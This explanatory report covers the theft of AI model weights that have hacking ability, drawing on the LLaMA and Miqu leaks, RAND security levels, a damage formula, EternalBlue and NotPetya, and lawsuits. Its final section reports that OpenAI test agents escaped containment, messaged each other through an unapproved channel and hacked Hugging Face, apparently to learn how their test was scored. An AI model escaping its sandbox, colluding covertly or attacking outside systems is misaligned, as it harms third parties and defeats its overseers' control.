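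Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In November it said hackers had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which draws on Bloomberg, describes the weights as partially created models. Access to a file doesn't prove that anyone copied it, and nothing public suggests that any of these models was restricted. Much of Fireworks's business involves models whose weights are free to download, so some of the files may have been adaptations of those models.

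At the end of September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights were known and that the companies had not immediately commented. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a government that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret.

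### Two models that escaped

In a study of how developers can protect weights, RAND (2024) counts one case "and arguably two" in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta developed one of the models and the French company Mistral the other.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used a file-sharing network in which each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub, which took down some material that helped people get the model, but the notices did not affect copies already on private computers. Within two weeks of Meta's announcement, a programmer had published free software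 that could run a small version of the model on a laptop.

Nobody knows how many people obtained LLaMA. Meta kept giving it to approved researchers, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden signal that can help a developer trace a copy but not recover it. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral and did not demand that the model be taken down.

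No public evidence links a major attack to the Meta or Mistral leak, and nobody appears to have paid damages. But both models were far weaker than the ones developers now restrict, so the lack of visible harm is weak evidence of what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview were stolen. Meta and Mistral also found out quickly because the leakers posted the models in public, which a thief who wanted a model for private use would have no reason to do.

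### RAND's five security levels

For each level on its scale, RAND gives a rough size for the strongest attack that a developer's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
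| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the strongest state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection against the strongest attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, says only that such defences "could plausibly thwart" them.

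On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, takes the rating to mean that the companies can hold off criminals but perhaps not states. That is a fair reading for a company that has fully reached SL-3, but if Rosen is right, a well-organized criminal group or an insider might also be able to steal the weights.

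Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. It had already conceded in an August risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had adequate defences. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous assessments because Anthropic had little to gain from making it. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

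Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said the companies did not publicly state their levels and offered only a personal estimate. The speaker also said developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though less often than before.

Rosen said that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the companies' work. RAND also notes that a commercial model has to be available online to its customers, so its developer can't isolate it completely.

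### What a thief could do with the file

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group has obtained the weights of a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief would need only the model's *architecture*, the design that determines how the numbers in the file fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. It estimated the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at its 32-step simulated network would cost at most $500.

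Advertised prices are now lower. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of such an attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models that anyone can download for free. A thief would probably pay more per token than a large company that keeps its machines busy all day, but each attack would still cost very little compared with a ransom.

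Getting the machines to run a stolen model is harder. RAND says that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, nearly all of which must fit in the memory of specialized chips. A two-terabyte model would need roughly one or two servers, each with eight of the largest AI chips. An intelligence agency would already have these, and a rich criminal group could buy or rent them, though attacking many targets at once would take more servers. Either would pay far less than the developer paid to train the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

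The thief would also need software that lets the model use hacking tools and keep track of an attack. Free programs such as Artex already do this.

The only safeguards left would be the model's trained refusals. OpenAI's August figures showed the extent to which further training can weaken these, and AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse them easily. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on downloadable models were "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). That is probably about right for a group with competent engineers, though a little too strong for a thief without those skills.

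### Whether the developer would notice

RAND expects the size of the weights file to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, which gives the developer some chance of catching a thief. But AI companies have recently taken months to discover serious incidents on their own systems.

Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during security tests as early as April 2026. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found out only in late July, when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told them that Anthropic found the break-ins because it had started looking for them. Nobody stole weights in those incidents, but a theft could also go unnoticed if the developer wasn't looking for it.

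Fireworks noticed its first breach on 6 October and began telling customers the next day. It had not yet detected any unauthorized access to their models or datasets, and it did not say otherwise for about a month. One customer, the software company Notion, heard about the breach on 2 November and learned four days later that the hackers might have reached its customers' data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

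After a successful theft, neither the developer nor the victims could easily tell that the thief was using the model. A sudden rise in skilled attacks could come from the stolen model or from improvements in free models. Unless the thief boasted or published the weights, the best chance of finding out would probably be an informant or an intercepted message.

### What a government could do

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered a case in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful American model, probably with an insider's help. They concluded that the US government would have few options because it could not "unrelease" the weights. It might need an agreement with everyone who had a copy, which is conceivable with one government but hopeless with dozens of criminal groups.

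They therefore focus mostly on prevention. If the government learned of a planned theft, it could order the data centre locked down, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected state or disrupt the hackers' systems before the attack. For the most dangerous models, it could require developers to keep the weights on computers with no outside connection, or move the work into a secure national laboratory. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator check security before training starts, so that protection is in place before there are weights to steal.

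Wasil and colleagues also found that an official who heard about a threat might not know whom to tell, and that a senior official might not understand why it was serious. They recommended a hotline, auditors working inside AI companies, written plans and regular drills. When they wrote, an executive order by President Biden imposed some federal reporting duties, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two years after their study, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents as the third most cost-effective priority in the field.

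The 2024 study may be too pessimistic about what a government could do after the theft of a hacking model. It considers a thief who uses the stolen model to build increasingly powerful AI systems, which is much harder to contain. With a hacking model, the government could at least warn likely targets and get more defenders access to the original, which the developer still has. The original would probably find many of the same flaws as the stolen copy. An order like the one in June 2026, which took the models away from every customer, would be a mistake here because it would slow the repairs without affecting the thief.

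### How long the thief's advantage would last

A stolen model adds less to what attackers can do once they can download an equally good one for free. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

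AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This limit matters because a thief would presumably target a model that had just made such a jump.

British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 and Mythos Preview 22. On that test, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, since it came out in July and Opus 4.6 in February. The testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

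Kimi K3 did much worse at exploiting flaws in Chrome, Google's web browser. Testers gave it 41 known flaws in one component of the browser, and it gained full control through none of them, while leading American models did so through 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks it. The article has no direct evidence for this, but if it is true, someone who stole Claude's weights would get the hacking skills that a model trained on its answers would miss.

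The lag probably depends on the target. Free models may catch up within months for attacks on a small firm with poor security, but they could take much longer for attacks on a well-protected browser or operating system, and nobody has published a good estimate. In late July, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues to expect a "Chinese Mythos" by the end of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, roughly 9 to 12 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is one analyst's forecast, but it is a reasonable figure for a slow case.

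### A worked estimate

A simple formula for the damage counts only the stolen model's added capability:

*damage = groups with the model × (successful attacks per group per month with the model − successful attacks without it) × average loss per attack × months until open models catch up*

The number of months can differ from the lag, because AISI measured the lag from the release of a closed model to the release of an equally good open one. If the lag is six months, a thief who takes the weights two months after release has four months left, and one who takes them two months before release has eight.

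Suppose that a criminal group steals a restricted model on the day its developer releases it to selected users. All of these inputs are invented:

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Groups with the model | 1 |
| Successful attacks per month with the model | 6 |
| Successful attacks per month without it | 4 |
| Average loss per successful attack | $3 million |
| Months until open models catch up | 6 |

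The model lets the group carry out two extra attacks a month, which together cost the victims $6 million a month. Over six months, the theft causes $36 million of damage. The group's attacks cost $108 million in total, but $72 million of that damage would have happened without the theft. A newspaper that attributed all $108 million to the theft would report three times the correct figure.

The next table changes the lag and the number of groups and keeps everything else the same.

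| Months until open models catch up | 1 group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $24 million | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
| 7 | $42 million | $420 million | $4.2 billion |
| 12 | $72 million | $720 million | $7.2 billion |

The number of groups using the model affects the estimate more than the value chosen from AISI's range. Going from one group to ten multiplies the damage by ten, while going from the bottom of the range to the top raises it by 75%. The number of groups depends mostly on whether the thief keeps the model, sells it or publishes it. A spy agency would probably keep it. A criminal group might sell a few copies. If someone posted the file online, as happened with LLaMA, any group with enough chips could use it.

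The figures for 100 groups are probably too high, because the groups would compete for the same victims and a wave of attacks would push companies to improve their defences. But even if those effects cut the damage by 80%, 100 groups would still do 20 times as much harm as one.

An average loss of $3 million also leaves out rare disasters. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread by itself from company to company, caused losses often estimated at about $10 billion, more than any figure in the table. If the stolen model made one more attack like that possible, the loss from it would matter more than anything else in the estimate.

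### The number nobody can measure

After a theft, investigators might be able to count the attacks the group carried out, but never how many it would have carried out without the model. The invented figure of four attacks a month is therefore the weakest part of the estimate. If the group would have managed five a month anyway, the damage falls from $36 million to $18 million, and if it would have managed two, the damage rises to $72 million.

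Kimi K3's test scores suggest that a group without the stolen model could still attack small, badly defended companies, so the estimate of attacks without the theft should be above zero. But the scores are only a little help in estimating that number, because how many attacks a group manages each month also depends on its skill, its staff and how many targets it has found.

Estimating losses separately for each type of victim can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose that five of the group's six attacks each month hit small firms, which lose $1 million each, and the sixth hits a bank, which loses $13 million. The average loss is still $3 million. Without the stolen model, the group would have hit four of the small firms but not the bank. The theft therefore adds the losses of one small firm and the bank, which come to $14 million a month, or $84 million over six months. Multiplying the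 two extra attacks by the average loss gives only $6 million a month. The simple formula is too low because it treats the extra attacks as typical, when the main reason attackers steal a restricted model is to hit targets they couldn't reach with free models.

Open models improve gradually during those months, so the thief's advantage shrinks before it disappears. If the attacks possible without the stolen model rose steadily from four a month to six over the half-year, the $36 million estimate would fall by half, to $18 million. Defenders who use the original model to repair flaws would reduce the damage further. But the damage could be greater if the thief saved unknown flaws found with the model and used them long after open models had caught up, or trained the stolen copy to make it better. It is hard to say which effects would be larger.

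The formula works less well when the thief is a state. An intelligence agency already has skilled hackers, so it could break into many of its targets without the model, though perhaps more slowly. Much of what it would steal, such as military plans or the names of informants, has no market price. An estimate of how many extra systems the agency could enter with the model would be more honest than a sum of money.

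## Stolen hacking tools: EternalBlue and the Trenchant exploits

Nobody has yet had to add up the damage from a stolen restricted model, but people have added up the damage from stolen hacking tools. In April 2017 a group of hackers published EternalBlue, a secret exploit for Windows, and within three months other attackers had used it in two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold secret exploits to a Russian broker. As with a restricted model, the owners of these tools shared them with very few people because of what others could do with them.

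### How EternalBlue got out

EternalBlue took control of a computer through a flaw in how Windows shared files over a network, without the user having to open anything or click on a link. Microsoft and most researchers attribute the tool to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, though the US government has never confirmed this. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

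Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unknown, published EternalBlue online. Users had almost two months to install the patch before the WannaCry attack began on 12 May, and more than three months before NotPetya followed on 27 June.

WannaCry was *ransomware*, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money to unscramble them. According to the security company Symantec, its makers had used an earlier version against a few organizations between February and April. That version was almost identical but spread without EternalBlue, and it stayed obscure. The version with EternalBlue reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). This is unusually good evidence that the stolen tool made the attackers more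 capable, because they already had everything else.

EternalBlue's contribution to the damage from NotPetya is harder to measure, because NotPetya had other ways to spread. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, explains that NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords from it with a tool already common among hackers, and use them to get into patched computers. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a company that had patched all the others. EternalBlue made the attack spread much more easily, but some of the damage would have happened without it.

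### What WannaCry cost the British health service

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 mostly shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some staff used pen and paper instead. WannaCry also infected 595 doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

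NHS managers counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was above 19,000. They did not count cancelled appointments with family doctors or diverted ambulance patients. The attack could have been considerably worse if a security researcher had not activated a kill switch on the first evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to install the patch, but it had no power to make them do so, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. Every infected organization had computers that were unpatched or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which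 Microsoft still supported, so the free March patch would have protected them.

A year later the Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost at £92 million. Of that, £19 million was for lost patient care, on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week. Almost all of the rest, £72 million, was for computer support in the following weeks. The department had no systematic data on this support, so it assumed how much each organization needed, based on its size and how badly the attack had disrupted it.

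The department said both figures were approximate. Researchers at Imperial College London later examined hospital records and estimated that the infected trusts lost £5.9 million worth of activity. Their figure leaves out the 46 trusts that were disrupted but not infected, which may account for some of the gap with the department's £19 million. They also found no increase in deaths.

The worldwide loss is much less certain. Within days of the attack, Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risks for insurers, estimated that it could reach $4 billion, while others expected hundreds of millions. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, none of it from NHS organizations.

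### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but paying it was useless. Crosignani and colleagues note that its makers had not designed it to track the codes that would unlock victims' files. They conclude that Russian military intelligence meant to cripple Ukrainian organizations and that the attack spread beyond them by accident.

The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It spread from Ukrainian offices through the networks of multinational companies. It infected about 10,000 machines at Merck, an American drug maker, within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling on Merck's insurance by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division.

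Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight large companies from financial filings and news reports.

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Drugs and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Delivery | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Medical transcription | $92 million |
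| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

The total is about $1.8 billion. Maersk estimated its own cost at $250 million to $300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017), which also reported a quarterly loss of $1.5 billion. The attack therefore accounts for at most a fifth of that loss. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, during which it handled about 80% of its usual volume, largely by hand.

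Figures for Merck's loss vary by source and purpose. Merck put lost sales at about $260 million for 2017 in its annual results, and a year later reported another $150 million for 2018. The $670 million in the table also includes manufacturing and repair costs, but only for 2017. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

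Some of the lost sales were only delayed. Merck had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced its 2017 sales by about $125 million. Replacing the doses in 2018 added about the same amount to that year's sales.

The companies' customers may have lost more than the companies did. Crosignani and colleagues compared customers' profits with those of similar firms and estimated that customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The first version of the study put the figure at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), so the estimate is sensitive to method.

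The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former adviser, confirmed to WIRED in 2018. The government has not published its calculations, and Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats the figure without giving a method. Adding the eight companies' losses to those of their customers gives $9.1 billion, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because that sum excludes Ukraine, where NotPetya did the most damage, as well as hospitals, government bodies and private companies. The security company Cybereason reached only $1.2 billion in late 2017 by adding up the losses companies had reported by then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. Ten billion dollars is a reasonable order of magnitude, but a court would want a better estimate.

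### Who the victims could pursue

American prosecutors charged nine men over WannaCry and NotPetya. In 2018 they charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry, and in 2021 they added two other North Koreans. In 2020 they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and said that just three of NotPetya's American victims had lost nearly $1 billion. No country is known to have arrested any of the nine.

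The United States and the European Union also imposed sanctions over both attacks. Sanctions can freeze a person's property, but they don't transfer it to victims. Britain and the United States had officially blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had infected Russian computers too.

American law also makes it very difficult to sue the foreign government. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because foreign states are immune unless the whole wrong occurred in the United States, and the spyware's operators were abroad. A victim of NotPetya would face the same objection.

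Victims might instead have blamed the NSA for keeping the flaw secret or for losing the tool. They can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims, but not those based on a *discretionary function*, meaning a decision that involves judgment about policy. This exception applies even if officials judged badly. Choosing whether to report a flaw to Microsoft or keep it for spying is a clear example, because officials must weigh the intelligence they would gain against everyone else's security.

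A claim over the loss of the tool would have had slightly better prospects. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function rule does not protect an official who breaks a specific mandatory instruction, because the official has no choice to make. A victim could have relied on that ruling if someone at the NSA broke a fixed rule about storing EternalBlue. But the evidence would be classified, and the government could refuse to produce it.

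The act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States, as the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), so it would not have helped the NHS, or Maersk with its losses in Denmark. American victims had two years to file a claim with the agency, and no public record suggests that any of them recovered money this way.

Congress can let people sue the government for failing to protect what it holds, as the Privacy Act does for some failures to protect personal records. After hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office, victims sued under that law and settled for $63 million in 2022. No similar law covers people hurt by a lost hacking tool.

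No one is known to have been punished for the leak itself. In 2019 a judge sentenced Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, to nine years in prison for taking home a huge amount of secret material, but prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it to the Shadow Brokers.

One American victim, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, did sue another company, the transcription firm Nuance. It accused Nuance of careless security and said that NotPetya had reached Heritage Valley through a network connection between the two. A federal court dismissed the claim in 2020, treating the dispute as a matter for the contract under which the connection was set up. Most victims were left to cover their losses with their own money or, if they had it, insurance.

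### Merck's insurance claim

Merck had 26 property insurance policies covering "all risks", including damage to computer data. Together they would pay up to $1.75 billion once Merck's losses passed $150 million. Most of the insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, and their consultant had concluded that Russia was very probably behind NotPetya.

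Merck sued in 2018 and won in the trial court in 2021. Eight insurers appealed, with about $699 million at stake, just under 40% of the total cover. They argued for the broadest meaning of "hostile", which would include any government act showing ill will or a desire to harm.

In May 2023 the appeal court disagreed. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting-software company and its civilian customers, whether or not a government was behind it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges found that courts had applied similar clauses only to a clear war or concerted military action. One earlier case concerned a factory near Saigon burned down by a military flare.

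The insurers had a serious argument based on the purpose of the war exclusion. The court had explained in an earlier case that insurers exclude war because they cannot price it, and an attack that spreads to 64 countries is very hard to price. The trial judge had answered that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks and could have changed the wording. That seems fair, since the insurer writes the policy and the customer has to rely on it.

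This was the first appeals court decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024 before it ruled. Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much of the $1.4 billion Merck recovered. Mondelez had settled a similar case with its insurer in 2022.

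Insurers have since changed the wording. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. A company in Merck's position today might lose a dispute with its insurers.

### The exploits that Peter Williams sold

Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and close allies. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, according to CyberScoop.

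Over three years Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, with a first payment for the components and further payments for continuing support. Williams received about $1.3 million, which he spent on a house, watches, jewellery and holidays.

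TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Trenchant put Williams in charge of the investigation after learning in October 2024 that one of its products had reached an outside broker. A company that relies on its senior staff to find an insider may unknowingly assign the investigation to the person responsible.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million, nearly nine times the most the broker had agreed to pay. The Justice Department has not explained how that figure was calculated. It covers only the employer's loss, not harm to anyone whose phone or computer the buyer attacked.

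On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, the bottom of the federal guideline range. Linwei Ding, whose theft from Google had caused almost no proven loss, received less than a seventh of that sentence. AliKhan also ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, the house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day.

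Forfeited money goes to the government. The court dealt separately with restitution, which goes to the victim, and later ordered Williams to pay $10 million, according to *US defense contractor who sold hacking tools to Russian broker*, which credits the journalist Kim Zetter with the story. That is less than a third of the admitted loss, and it may be hard to collect because he earned only $1.3 million from the sales.

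The US attorney in Washington, Jeanine Pirro, said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. She was describing what the tools could do, not how many devices had been attacked. The Justice Department has not named the exploits, as Lawfare points out, so victims can't tell whether Williams's thefts were involved in the attacks on them.

### How firmly Coruna is tied to Trenchant

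In early 2026 Google described Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit it had tracked through several users during 2025. A customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it first, in what Google called highly targeted operations for a government. Russian spies then used it against a limited number of Ukrainians, and finally Chinese criminals used it widely to steal money and cryptocurrency. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* quotes this account from TechCrunch.

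The sequence looks very much like what one would expect after a theft such as Williams's. Three separate claims are involved, however, and they have different support:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Coruna is an American government tool | Analysis of its code by the security company iVerify, which calls this "very likely" |
| Trenchant developed Coruna, at least in part | Two anonymous former L3Harris employees who knew its iPhone tools |
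| Williams sold Coruna or parts of it | None directly, though the dates and the Russian users fit |

Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, says TechCrunch's report shows that Coruna is "definitely" of American origin. "Probably" would be more accurate, although the two employees were in a position to know and their account agrees with iVerify's analysis. Even if Trenchant did develop Coruna, it could have got out through a customer rather than through Williams.

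Coruna exploits flaws that are mostly years old, and Apple has fixed most or all of them, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. It works on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. The Chinese criminals were therefore targeting people who had not updated their phones, much as WannaCry hit hospitals that had not installed a patch. Nobody has published how much money the criminals stole in total, and no victim is known to have sued L3Harris.

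### Comparing an exploit with a model

The comparison is closest when a thief takes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies, just as the NSA could not recall EternalBlue. If someone steals an account instead, the developer can close it.

Once a patch has made an exploit useless on the computers that install it, a stolen model can look for another flaw. Exploits also need maintenance because software changes, and a buyer normally depends on a skilled person to provide it. Under Williams's contracts, for example, the broker would keep paying him for support after buying the components. A capable model could do much of that work for its thief.

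The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue used and warned Microsoft, so Microsoft could repair it before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The developer of a stolen model can't list every flaw the copy will find, but defenders can use the original to find and repair many of them first, as in Project Glasswing. WannaCry and Coruna suggest that this would protect people who install updates promptly much better than everyone else, since patches existed in both cases but many people had not installed them.

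An exploit also leaves recognizable code behind, which let researchers establish that WannaCry contained EternalBlue and let Google follow Coruna from one group of users to the next. A model can write a different program for each target, so two of its attacks may have no code in common. Investigators might recognize patterns in a model's output, or capture the instructions an attacker gave it, as Amazon did with its decoys. But patterns shared with other copies or versions of the model would not show that the attacker used the stolen one.

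Losing an exploit like EternalBlue is in one respect more dangerous than losing a leading AI model, because the exploit, unlike the model, is small enough to send to anyone and runs on ordinary computers. But what a model produces can spread just as easily. If a thief uses the model to write an exploit as good as EternalBlue and then publishes it, attackers could use it much as they used EternalBlue in 2017.

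The legal rules that protect the NSA do not generally protect a private AI developer. Under a rule that goes back to *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor can share the government's immunity for work that the government validly told it to do. That immunity is unlikely to cover a company that carelessly lost a tool it was supposed to protect. L3Harris would have the same difficulty claiming immunity if a Coruna victim sued it.

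Victims of a stolen model would also be harder to blame. If an NHS trust could have sued the NSA, the government's lawyers would have pointed first to the alerts of March and April 2017. In many American states a victim's own carelessness reduces the compensation, and in a few it can defeat the claim. A hospital attacked through a flaw that only the stolen model had found would have no patch to install.

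## The lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

No court appears to have ruled on damage done with a stolen AI model. The nearest cases concern models that their developer still held. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. California and a nonprofit group have sued OpenAI over the attack, and Florida has cited it in an older lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, is investigating. The lawsuits and the investigation all raise the question of whether a developer is legally responsible for failing to contain a dangerous model.

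### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 and a stronger, unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, but the agents got out. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

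Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models' weights left OpenAI. The agents allegedly reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems, but nobody has published an estimate of what the break-in cost. Hugging Face, which has the most direct claim to compensation, worked with OpenAI on the response and does not appear to have sued.

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his two claims are public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

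To win on nuisance, Bonta has to show that the interference with the public's rights was both substantial and unreasonable. According to International Business Times UK, he argues that the danger careless testing poses to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. His best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million towards removing the hazard.

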